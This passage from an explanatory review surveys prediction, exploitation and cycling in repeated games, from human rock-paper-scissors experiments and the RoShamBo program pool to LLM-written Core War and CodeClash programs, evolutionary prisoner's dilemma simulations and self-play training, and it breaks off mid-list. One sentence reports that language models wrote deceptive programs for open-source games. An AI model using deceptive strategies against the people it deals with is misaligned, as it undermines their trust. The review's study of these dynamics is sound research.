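Over many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player can gain consistently only by predicting the opponent's moves. In chess, a player can also win by calculating further ahead, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from reading the opponent's habits. Experimenters have used repeated rock-paper-scissors to test whether people's play cycles, and programmers have held competitions that show how well prediction and counter-prediction work in practice.

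### People in continuous time

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), students played in groups of eight. Each student's payoff depended on the group's average mixture of moves, and a coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mixture would currently earn. The table gives each move's payoffs, with the "unstable" version of the game before the slash and the "stable" version after it.

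| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
| Paper | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

Both versions have the same single equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and the same equilibrium payoff of 48. Compared with a tie, a win in the unstable version adds only 6 or 12 points and a loss takes away 30 or 60, while in the stable version a win adds more than a loss takes away. If players drift towards their best responses, theory predicts that the group will spiral outward to a Shapley cycle in the unstable version and inward to the equilibrium in the stable one.

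Each period lasted three minutes. In two continuous-time treatments, students could change their mixture at any time. Changes took effect at once in one treatment and gradually in the other, where switching from one pure move to another took ten seconds. Two discrete treatments divided the period into 20 nine-second rounds, with everyone's choices taking effect together. Students could choose mixtures in one of these and only single moves in the other.

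With the unstable payoffs, the group average circled the equilibrium in the predicted direction in all four treatments, although the pattern was hard to see by eye in the discrete ones. In the slow treatment, it circled ten or more times in a typical period. With the stable payoffs, the average circled only in continuous time. Those cycles should have died out, but they shrank over successive periods and then levelled off with the group still about 0.1 from the equilibrium mixture.

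The researchers also compared two predictions of average play, the Nash equilibrium and the time average of the Shapley cycle.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| Shapley time average, unstable game | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Unstable, continuous, instant | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
| Unstable, continuous, slow | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
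| Unstable, discrete, mixtures | 23% | 34% | 43% | 49.7 |
| Unstable, discrete, single moves | 21% | 34% | 46% | 50.7 |
| Stable, discrete, single moves | 25% | 32% | 43% | 47.6 |

The Shapley average is closer to the observed frequencies in three of the four unstable treatments, but not in the slow treatment, which had some of the clearest cycles. The stable game (last row) has no Shapley cycle to average, and play in it showed no consistent rotation, yet its frequencies are almost the same as those in the first unstable treatment. Frequencies near the Shapley prediction are therefore weak evidence that a Shapley cycle produced them.

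Higher earnings in the unstable game are not conclusive evidence of cycling either. A tie there pays each player 60, while the winner's and loser's payoffs average between 33 and 51. Groups therefore tend to earn more when their members cluster on the same move, whether or not that move rotates over time.

The direction of rotation is better evidence. Cason and colleagues ran the slow treatment with a third table, which was also unstable but reversed which move beat which, and the cycles turned the other way. Random fluctuation would not cause this reversal. The coloured map may still have helped produce the cycles, since it showed students their best response at every moment, and the researchers ask whether the cycles depend on it.

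### Responses to winning and losing

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) gave players much less information. They divided 360 students into groups of six and had each group play 300 discrete rounds, with new random pairs each time. Students learned only their own result and their opponent's move. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group.

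On average the students played 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors, close to the equilibrium of one third each. But the groups drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to slightly too much scissors and back to rock. This happened at all five payoff levels, including the one where a win paid 2, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum game. The drift was slow and noisy. One cycle took 32 to 56 rounds on average, and 11 of the 59 groups analysed rotated slightly the other way over the whole session.

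The slow pace may explain why Cason and colleagues found little or no cycling in discrete rounds. At this rate, one of their 20-round periods would contain only about half a cycle.

Wang and colleagues traced the drift to how students reacted to the previous result. Winners tended to repeat their move. When a win paid at least twice as much as a tie, losers most often switched to the move that beats the one they had just lost to. In a group where rock is common, most scissors players lose to rock and switch to paper, while most paper players win and stay with paper. Paper therefore becomes more common, and the same process then makes scissors more common.

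The loser's response would make sense against the same opponent in every round, because it beats a winner who repeats their last move. In this experiment, the next opponent was the same person only one time in five. Students may have brought the habit from games against a single opponent.

A model using only these reactions closely reproduced the speed of the drift. With a win worth 4, for example, it predicted 0.030 laps a round, and the groups averaged 0.031. A model in which students reacted only to their own last move predicted almost no rotation. But the researchers took the reaction rates from the same games whose rotation they wanted to explain, so the agreement shows that the reactions are enough to produce the drift, but not where the reactions come from. In the review *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game*, Zhou (2016) suggests that they may come from some underlying learning process. He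 adds that the model produces group cycles even if no individual prefers switching in one direction over the other, so a group can cycle without any of its members intending to stay one step ahead.

### How Iocaine Powder second-guesses an opponent

In 1999 Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised the first international programming competition for rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and entrants knew in advance that the pool included deliberately weak programs. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999), he told entrants that they could not submit a purely random player, and that such a program would finish near the middle of the rankings anyway because it cannot exploit other programs.

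The winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, which came first in all 25 runs of the open competition, according to a write-up reposted by Boing Boing (2002). The program combines several predictors, including one that counts the opponent's moves and others that search the record for earlier occurrences of the last few rounds and check what came next. Lanctot and colleagues describe the program as deriving six strategies from each prediction.

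Suppose a predictor based on past habits forecasts that the opponent will play rock. The opponent might apply to Iocaine Powder's record the same predictor, which would forecast paper.

| Strategy | Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's expected move | Iocaine Powder's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It follows its habit | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | It expects strategy 1 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | It expects strategy 2 | Paper | Scissors |
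| 4 | It expects Iocaine Powder to follow its own habit | Scissors | Rock |
| 5 | It expects strategy 4 | Paper | Scissors |
| 6 | It expects strategy 5 | Rock | Paper |

Reasoning three steps deeper leads back to the same move, so three levels for each of the two forecasts cover every depth of "I know that you know" reasoning.

In any round, two of the six strategies lead to each move, so the predictor alone does not determine what to play. The program keeps a score of what each strategy would have won so far and plays the one with the highest score. If the opponent starts to anticipate strategy 1, that strategy's score falls and strategy 2's rises. The predictors also include random guessing, so the program can fall back on it when every other approach is losing.

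This rule is fictitious play applied to strategies instead of moves, so an opponent with a copy of the program could compute its next move in any round where the program doesn't choose randomly. This was difficult to exploit in the competition because programs weren't told whom they were facing.

### The pool of 43 programs

Lanctot and colleagues assembled 43 programs, most of them from the first competition, and had every pair play 1,000 matches of 1,000 rounds. Some programs are simple, such as one that always plays rock and another that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others switch between several strategies during a match. A program's score is its average winnings per match, and its exploitability within the pool is its average loss to the program that does best against it.

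The best program was Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, which won the second competition by adding more advanced predictors to Iocaine Powder's design. It earned 288 points a match on average and lost at most 3.65 to any program in the pool. Iocaine Powder earned 255 and lost at most 5, while Phasenbott earned 232 but lost up to 112. For comparison, the random program, which nobody can exploit, had a measured loss of 1.2 by chance.

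Rock-paper-scissors can reward skill when players have time to learn about each other, even though its moves are cyclic and people often cite it as the purest case of a game without better or worse strategies. In a single round against an unknown opponent, every move is equally good. Over 1,000 rounds, though, the program Greenberg was clearly better than most of the pool, and nothing in the pool had a substantial advantage over it.

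### Exploiting without being exploited

*Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay by a hobbyist who spent years writing such programs, describes predicting the opponent and staying unpredictable as two goals "in constant tension". This tension is unavoidable in one respect, because only equilibrium play in every round is completely safe, and it wins only as often as it loses on average. Every program that wins consistently can therefore be exploited by some possible opponent.

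But Greenberg earned more than Phasenbott and also lost less. Without the two competition winners, the published top ten does look like a trade-off between winnings and losses. Shofar earned 152 points and lost at most 17, Boom earned 169 and lost at most 28, and Mod1bot earned 203 and lost at most 90. Part of this pattern arises because Lanctot and colleagues ranked programs by average winnings minus worst loss, so a program with a large loss could make the list only if it also had large winnings.

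The exploiter who always played paper against a rock-heavy mixture risked four times what it stood to gain in each round. In a longer match, a program can risk less relative to its possible gain, because it can stop exploiting when it starts to lose. By the regret bound given earlier, a suitable no-regret learner loses at most about 47 points on average over 1,000 rounds, even to an opponent that knows its rule. The same learner wins at least about 953 points on average against a program that always plays rock.

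Most opponents in the pool have habits subtler than favouring one move, and detecting them requires memory. Lanctot and colleagues tested four no-regret algorithms in several versions, including some that ran a separate learner for each sequence of recent moves.

| No-regret algorithms | Average winnings | Largest average loss in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of recent rounds | 48 to 67 | 22 to 35 |
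| Separate learner for each possible last round | 165 to 178 | 48 to 91 |
| Separate learner for each possible last two rounds | 171 to 175 | 100 to 155 |
| One learner choosing among rules based on the last round | 157 to 165 | 16 to 24 |

The first three rows, which share one design, do show a trade-off between exploitation and risk. Remembering two rounds instead of one barely raised the winnings but made the worst losses much larger, perhaps because a learner that has to learn separately in 81 situations takes longer to correct its mistakes. The fourth version uses simple rules, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. It earned nearly as much as the versions with memory and lost less than the version without, so a better design can increase exploitation while reducing risk.

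### What exploitability within a pool leaves out

The figure of 3.65 is a lower limit on Greenberg's exploitability, because the 43 programs may not include the best possible exploiter. For instance, Flatbot3 might have looked much less exploitable than it is if the pool had not included Antiflatbot, a program designed to exploit it.

Lanctot and colleagues trained exploiters to estimate how much exploitation the pool misses. They used two learning algorithms, each with four lengths of memory, to train eight opponents against every program. The best of the eight won 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the pool member that did best against the program. These results give only a lower limit on how exploitable the programs are, because no exploiter received more than the last ten rounds as input or had access to its target's code.

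A neural network trained to predict each program's next move was right 48% to 94% of the time for the competition entries, well above the 33% expected by chance. This accuracy does not translate directly into points. For example, any good exploiter becomes easy to predict when it faces a program that always plays rock, but the rock program can't take advantage of that. The predictions show that the entries are far from random, but an exploiter would have to find out whether they stay predictable when it uses the predictions against them.

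### Learned players since 2023

When Lanctot and colleagues published the benchmark in 2023, none of their learned agents matched the two competition winners on winnings minus worst loss. PopRL came closest, after training partly against the 43 programs and partly against another learner of its own kind. Much of what such an agent learns is specific to its training opponents. A similar agent without the second learner won about 220 points a match when it trained against all 43 programs, but only 120 to 130 against programs left out of its training.

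Another agent used Chinchilla, a large language model that had no training in the game. Chinchilla predicted the opponent's next move from the moves so far, and the agent played whatever would beat the predicted move.

More recently, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write programs for the game. Their method is a deliberate sequence of exploitation and counter-exploitation:

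1. Start with one program.
2. Find an equilibrium among all the programs written so far.
3. Give the language model the code, or a description, of the programs used in that equilibrium, and ask it to write one that beats them.
4. Test the result, in most versions ask for improvements, and then add the new program to the collection.

After 20 repetitions, the final equilibrium mixture was tested against the same 43 programs. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had already released a successor by the time the paper appeared, so newer models may do better.

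| Agent | Average winnings | Largest average loss in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| PopRL (2023) | 258 | 11 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters (2023) | 201 | 46 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters (2026) | 193 | 67 |
| Gemini programs, revised after losses (2026) | 160 | 38 |
| Gemini programs, improved by evolutionary search (2026) | 51 | 25 |
| Neural networks trained in the same kind of sequence (2026) | −109 | 423 |

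Evolutionary search made the Gemini programs hard to beat but poor at exploiting others. Hennes and colleagues explain that as weak programs drop out of the equilibrium, later programs gain nothing from being able to exploit them. This kind of contest can therefore produce strong players that don't exploit an opponent's obvious mistakes. When the model received no information about opponents, its programs still won 135 points on average but lost as many as 614 to one opponent.

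The best single program won 238 points on average, which would place it between Iocaine Powder and Phasenbott. Hennes and colleagues chose it for its results against these same 43 opponents, so the figure probably overstates its strength somewhat. It has 32 predictors and gives much more weight to those that have recently done well. It also estimates which move the opponent expects from it and plays the counter to the opponent's likely reply, much like strategy 4 in Iocaine Powder. This may not be an entirely independent discovery, since strategies from the early competitions have been public for more than two decades, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included strategies for the game.

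### Rankings in a different pool

All these scores depend on the 43 opponents. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied that dependence in *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, using 54 agents of 18 types, including neural networks, statistical predictors and simple rules. Matches lasted 500 rounds, and many agents kept learning as they played.

In the full pool, small recurrent networks, which process the moves in order and carry a memory forward, took the first six places. The best earned about 0.2 points a round. In a smaller pool of 19 agents, an actor-critic learner, which adjusts its strategy using its estimates of future reward, was the clear leader. The rank correlation between the two pools was 0.65, where 1 means an identical order.

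The most exploitable agents strongly affected the rankings. Five agents based on decision trees lost more than 81,000 points between them in the full pool, over three times what the top three agents won in total. In a separate tournament of nine agents that excluded these five, a recurrent network still came first, but another actor-critic learner, one version of which had placed tenth out of 54, finished last. Its earlier high rank apparently came from points won against opponents that were left out of the smaller tournament.

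The preprint also reports 177 strategy cycles of three agents. The count alone is weak evidence that the cycles are real, because the 18 types form 816 possible trios, and about 204 cycles would be expected if a coin toss decided the winner of each pairing. The margins are more informative. In the strongest cycle, according to the supplement by Deng, Xu and colleagues, a program that counts the opponent's moves beats one that resets its count when the opponent seems to change. The second program beats one that predicts from the opponent's last move, and this third program beats the first. The smallest of these margins is 37 points a match, averaged over ten repetitions. Between two random players, such an average would typically differ from zero by about 6 points, so this cycle is probably real. The tenth-strongest cycle includes a margin of only 16 points, and many of the weaker cycles may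 be due to chance.

An agent's rank also depends on the scoring method. By total points, random play came seventh among the 18 types in the smaller pool, which fits Billings' prediction that such a program would finish roughly in the middle. The supplement also ranks the agents by α-Rank, which models a population that keeps switching, with some random errors, to whatever beats its current strategy. Each agent's score is the share of time the population spends on it. Random play came first by this measure because no opponent can gain much by replacing it.

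## Evolutionary simulations of competing strategies

In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, a cycle does not lower the players' average payoff, but evolutionary simulations often use games in which everyone can lose at once. The computer keeps a population of strategies, has them play each other, and gives those with higher payoffs a larger share of the next generation, with occasional random mutations. The population adapts even though no individual learns, and mutants can exploit whatever habits have spread.

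### One turn of the prisoner's dilemma cycle

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Suppose two players get 2 points each in a round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. After every round there is a 90% chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* gives the usual way to score such a match, which in its normalised form is

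$$\Pi_{AB} = (1-\delta)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\delta^i\,\pi^i_{AB}.$$

Here $\pi^i_{AB}$ is what strategy A earns against strategy B in round $i$, and $\delta$ is the chance of another round. The factor $1-\delta$ turns the expected total into a payoff per round.

Three strategies are enough to produce a cycle. A defector always defects and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates. A reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. The table lists what the row strategy earns.

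| | Against a defector | Against a reciprocator | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Reciprocator | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In a population of defectors, each defector earns 1 and a single reciprocator earns only 0.9. But reciprocators earn 2 from each other, so once they make up more than a ninth of the population, they earn more than defectors and spread. In a small population, mutation and luck can raise their share above that threshold.

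When everyone else reciprocates, an unconditional cooperator earns 2 points, the same as the reciprocators. Nothing selects against it, so its share can grow by chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds that tit-for-tat may earn slightly less, because the player has to interpret the other's last move before responding. If tit-for-tat loses even 0.05 points a round this way, unconditional cooperators gain on reciprocators in every generation.

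Defectors can return once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population. At 60%, for instance, a rare defector earns 2.28 while everyone else earns 2. The defectors spread mainly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators, and average earnings fall as these cooperators run out. If enough reciprocators are left, earnings recover at once. If not, the defectors take over and everyone earns 1 again.

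To see this cycle, an observer has to compare what each strategy earns in the whole population. A reciprocator never finishes ahead of its opponent, and it loses to a defector by 0.9 to 1.2. It displaces defectors only because reciprocators do well with each other. Testing new versions against old ones pair by pair works in zero-sum games, but it would not reveal the cycle here.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, observed oscillations among all three of these strategies in finite populations with mutation, even though universal defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, where anyone who deviates alone does worse. Nowak and Sigmund (1989), in *Oscillations in the evolution of reciprocity*, studied populations of strategies that can also randomise and described their evolution as highly complex and unpredictable.

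### Why no strategy is safe

Adding more strategies doesn't help a population find a stable one. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) starts from the theoretical result that every Nash equilibrium can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants. The first mutant typically earns exactly as much as the residents, so it can spread by chance, and its presence makes the population vulnerable to a second mutant.

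Unconditional cooperators can spread by drift in a population of reciprocators, which then allows defectors to invade. A population of defectors is vulnerable in the same way when more strategies are included. A cautious reciprocator defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns 1 like everyone else and its share can drift upward. A more patient strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. It earns 0.81 against a defector but 1.8 against a cautious reciprocator, because the two cooperate from the second round on. Once cautious reciprocators make up about a fifth of the population, the patient strategy earns more than 1 on average and can invade.

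Only the second step in each sequence involves a gain at someone's expense. The first step adds or removes a response that no current opponent tests. Reciprocators, for example, lose their defence against defectors while there are no defectors around. Similarly, in the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Hennes and colleagues, nothing kept the programs good at beating weak opponents once those opponents had disappeared.

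García and van Veelen tested the theory with simulations and found the same instability, which they argue is unavoidable however strategies are represented. Populations moved between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They suggest that greater cognitive ability may therefore do little to stop the cycling, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which kinds of mutation occur. A simulation that allows only a few strategies can miss this instability because it may leave out the mutants that would have undermined the apparent winner.

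### Predators and prey

Predators and prey are a more obvious place to look for escalation because their interests are directly opposed. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller developed their chart of current individuals against ancestral opponents for simulations of pursuit and evasion. In 1998 Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano asked whether arms races arise when small wheeled robots evolve as predators and prey. Neural networks controlled the predator, which had better vision, and the prey, which could move faster.

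Nolfi and Floreano extended Cliff and Miller's comparison to opponents from all generations, including later ones. In their basic set-up, later robots were often no better overall than earlier ones. They attributed this to cycling, in which changes on each side eventually made the other's abandoned strategies effective again. Progress lasted longer when the prey had richer sensors, or when selection used opponents from many earlier generations.

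Rotation could also be a way of adapting, though. Nolfi and Floreano argued that in some circumstances a simple strategy that evolution can easily modify serves a robot's descendants better than a complex one that works against many opponents. A population can therefore switch strategies effectively even if none of its members does well against every opponent.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* returned to predator and prey robots two decades later with a different selection method. Its algorithm discards changes that help a robot against current opponents but make it worse against others. With this method, the robots kept improving over many generations, and their behaviour generally became more complex, although some improvements came without added complexity. The result supports the view that selection for immediate advantage caused the rotation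 in the earlier experiments.

In a simulation with 100 attackers and 100 defenders, testing every pair takes 10,000 matches per generation. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that this is practical when each match is a fast simulation but much less so when each requires calls to a language model. The paper suggests sampling opponents or estimating some results, which saves computation but could miss an opponent that exposes a weakness.

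### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues ran matches that used little compute, and used a language model only to write the competitors. These are programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which rivals take turns executing one instruction at a time in a shared circular memory of 8,000 cells. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a program can overwrite part of its rival with an instruction that makes the rival crash. The last program running wins. Some programs scatter lethal instructions across the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for their rival before attacking.

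Each run repeats the following loop:

1. Start with one program as the opponent.
2. Have the language model GPT-4.1 mini write new programs or modify existing ones.
3. Let each candidate fight earlier champions, with all of them in the memory together. The programs still running share a fixed number of points at each time step.
4. Keep the best candidate for each combination of two traits, the number of parallel processes it starts and the amount of memory it covers, so that one successful design doesn't crowd out the rest.
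5. Make the highest-scoring candidate the new champion, which never changes again, and begin the next round.

A single round produces effective exploiters. Kumar and colleagues evolved one program against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of the human-written programs, at least one evolved program won or drew. But the average evolved program won or drew against only 27.9% of them, so most had learned to beat one particular opponent.

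The longer experiment ran the loop from each of 96 human-written programs. It also varied the history, the number of recent champions that a new program has to face. To measure progress outside a program's own lineage, the experiment tested its generality, defined as the share of 317 human-written programs that it beat or tied.

Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each program trained only against the latest champion (a history of one). Those runs also produced many three-way cycles, so a lineage's champions can form cycles even as the lineage improves against outsiders. One program, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80% of the human programs and drew with another 4%.

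Programs from different runs also came to perform more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each program by its scores against all the human opponents, and the differences in these scores between runs shrank over the rounds, although the code did not become more similar. They compare this to unrelated animals evolving eyes independently. Every run used the same language model, so a bias in what the model writes may have contributed to the similarity in performance.

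### Testing the signs of convergence

Within each run, the performance of successive champions also changed less and less. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to this slowdown and concluded that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. On such a curve, the rate of change falls by the same amount each time the number of rounds grows tenfold. A rate that had halved by round 10 would reach zero in round 100, while one that had dropped by only a tenth would not reach zero until round 10 billion.

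This is weak evidence that the contest would end. A falling logarithmic curve always reaches zero, so fitting one assumes convergence. A curve that levelled off above zero might fit the same rounds about as well.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the design also explains part of the slowdown. When each program faces all earlier champions, the newest champion is the only opponent in round 1, one of two in round 2 and one of ten in round 10. The set of opponents therefore changes less each round, even if the newest champion is very different from the others. When each program faces only the latest champion, the opponent is new in every round, so a slowdown there would be better evidence that the programs themselves were settling.

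A cycle that slows down is not necessarily ending. In rock-paper-scissors, players using fictitious play switch moves less and less often but never stop cycling through them.

The same example helps interpret the 77% fall in three-way cycles when the history grew from one champion to ten. If the game were rock-paper-scissors and the lineage began with rock, the champions with a history of one would be rock, paper and scissors in turn. With a history of ten, they would follow the pattern of fictitious play: one rock, three papers, five scissors and then seven rocks.

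| Rounds | Three-way cycles, history of one | Three-way cycles, history of ten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 294 | 280 | 5% |

A longer history can thus reduce the count over a short run just by slowing the rotation. The fall in Core War was larger than either of these, and the programs could also beat a wide range of outsiders. The fall probably reflects some real gain in versatility, but the count does not account for the size of each win. Close results can produce cycles by chance, even when averaged over 20 simulated battles.

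The old champions in the loop also never adapt to the program that beats them, which can make progress look easier than it is. In *CoDeL* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders of AI agents together, the defender improved much faster against a fixed attacker than against one that kept adapting.

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, moved closer to mutual adaptation by running four Core War lineages at once. The lineages exchanged champions after each round, so new programs also had to face opponents from outside their own lineage. All conditions used about the same total number of language model calls, so each of the four lineages had about a quarter as many as a lineage run alone. The table gives the average peak generality, measured against a fixed set of human-written programs.

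| Language model | One lineage | Four lineages, same model | Four lineages, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

Exchanging champions between different models gave the best result in every row, but exchanging them between copies of the same model made the results worse in two of the four rows. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The exchange also lets a lineage use another lineage's champion in writing its own programs, so some of the gain with mixed models may come from borrowing good code rather than from facing tougher opponents.

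### Programs that both sides keep rewriting

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight language models compete one-on-one at six programming games, including Core War, poker and a tank battle. In every round, both models edited their programs, the programs played each other, and both models received the match records. The main experiment had 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each.

In two-player Core War, the lead changed 18.2% of the time. It would change 50% of the time if each round were decided at random, and in every round if the loser always found an answer to the winner's latest program while the winner made no changes. With six players, the lead changed 48.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this more volatile, but picking randomly among six players would produce a new winner 83% of the time.

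Models seldom recovered after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest-rated model, won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, it won the next round less than 15% of the time. Yang and colleagues see this as an inability to reconsider a strategy or adapt to an opponent.

A low win rate after a loss is partly expected, because a model loses mostly to opponents that are better at the game. Suppose it wins 95% of rounds against half of its opponents and 47% against the others. It then wins 71% overall but only 51% after a loss, even if losing doesn't affect how it plays. The reported figure is lower, which fits the researchers' explanation, though larger differences between opponents could also produce it.

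The way the models worked gives more direct evidence that they rarely exploited each other. Yang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each edit had any basis in the match records or in tests, and checked its judgements against human ones. Every model except the two Claude Sonnet models made unfounded edits in more than 65% of rounds. Only Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in most rounds.

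Letting models see the opponent's previous program made little difference. In a Core War experiment with three models, Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main ratings for the same game, which put Sonnet 4.5 far ahead of GPT-5, so the exact changes deserve little weight.

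The models' code kept changing in these tournaments, and as the rounds went on, a model's solutions to the same task grew less alike from one tournament to another. The stable leads are therefore not evidence that the models converged to strong play. Lead changes also don't show whether abandoned strategies returned. Testing that would require matches between late programs and the opponent's early ones. Newer models may also adapt better than these, which all date from 2025 or before.

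In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in agents that revised their programs over repeated tournaments. The agents struggled to learn from their opponents and their own results at the same time, and those that wrote the best first programs did not always improve the most.

More recent models can learn a good deal from an opponent's play when that is their only task. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the match records of hidden programs from *CodeClash* and let them design test opponents to provoke informative behaviour. Each model then wrote a program meant to make the same moves as the hidden program. These reconstructions closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program's behaviour and the target's. When the models used their reconstructions to write counter-programs, they gained a measurable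 advantage, especially the weaker models.

More expensive models did not always exploit the targets better. Gemma 4 31B closed 51% of the gap for about 6 cents a run, and GPT-5 closed 72% for between 1 and 3 dollars. GPT-5.5 cost between 7 and 13 dollars without a clear improvement. Stronger programs were not noticeably harder to reconstruct, but the targets all came from the top of the rankings and differed little in strength. The targets also stayed fixed, so the experiment tested exploitation but not counter-exploitation.

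Training against a growing set of champions seems to help programs generalise, as it did in *Digital Red Queen*. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), language models improved programs for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three. The system adds each new champion to the set of opponents and gives extra weight to whichever opponent the champion does worst against. Its programs won 61.7% of games against opponents they had never met. A rival system that used the same language model but a fixed set of opponents won 78% of games against those opponents and only 34.2% against new ones. Both systems ran the same number of search steps, but the one with the growing set used more computing.

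If a game contains strong cycles, a single strategy may not be able to beat all its predecessors, so *COvolve* (2026) keeps a mixture of strategies. One language model writes strategies, and another designs environments that are difficult for them. The system chooses among the stored strategies with the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium, and each new environment has to be hard for this whole mixture, not just for the latest strategy.

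In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, a program can be written to cooperate only when its opponent's code shows that it will cooperate too, which is not possible in the ordinary game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that language models wrote cooperative programs for games of this kind, but also deceptive ones and others that maximised their own payoff. Visible code therefore makes it possible to avoid mutual defection, but does not remove the incentive to exploit.

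### Escalation and fluctuation in bacteria and viruses

Competing strategies can also be studied without simulation, by letting bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, adapt to each other in the laboratory. According to the review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, early experiments usually stopped after no more than one and a half rounds of defence and counter-defence, when the bacteria developed a resistance that the viruses could not overcome. Other contests escalate for longer. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, the estimated chance of infection rose from 0.05% with viruses from day 4 to 1.5% with those from day 12, whichever day the bacteria came from. Alex Hall and colleagues reported in 2011 that escalation between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus slowed down over time,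 while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They attributed the change to the increasing loss of fitness from resisting, or infecting, many different types. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* likewise predicts that a sustained arms race will reduce fitness so much that one side may die out. But fluctuation alone does not establish that a loss of fitness is responsible. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains that viruses that specialise in the most common bacteria can lose the ability to infect types that used to be common, which gives rare bacteria an advantage and produces the same pattern. To measure directly how much resistance reduces fitness, experimenters can grow resistant and susceptible bacteria together without the virus and see which multiplies faster.

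## Training runs in large strategy games

A company that trains a program for a large strategy game usually must also create its opponents. These agents exploit each other's habits as rivals would, but one designer decides which agents train against each other, which old versions to keep and how each agent learns. DeepMind used this control to keep training from cycling. It built a varied pool of opponents for the computer game StarCraft II and changed the learning rule for the board game Stratego.

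### Why self-play can stall

Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner. An agent learns little from an opponent it always beats, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that under the Elo formula the learning signal from a much weaker opponent is close to zero. But plain self-play makes steady progress only if every version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

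Suppose an agent has a skill level, with each level worth 0.1 points, and one of three styles, which beat each other by 1 point as in rock, paper, scissors. In each round of training, the learner plays a copy of itself and can either change its style or raise its skill by one level. Raising its skill earns 0.1 points against the copy, while switching to the style that counters the copy's earns 1. Changing style is therefore the best choice every round, but after three changes the learner is back to its original style at the same skill level.

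If the learner trains against an equal mixture of all three styles, changing style doesn't raise its average score. Only more skill does, so the learner gets better. Self-play would also have worked if each level of skill had been worth more than 1 point, which may be why it succeeds in some games. Li and colleagues list 11 game-playing systems, five of which train only against their latest version, including AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go. OpenAI Five, which plays the computer game Dota 2, is among those that train against the latest version 80% of the time and a random past version otherwise.

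### Policy-space response oracles

H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published an algorithm called double oracle in 2003. It finds an equilibrium of a large game by solving a series of smaller ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to games in which every strategy is a trained neural network, or policy. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

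1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
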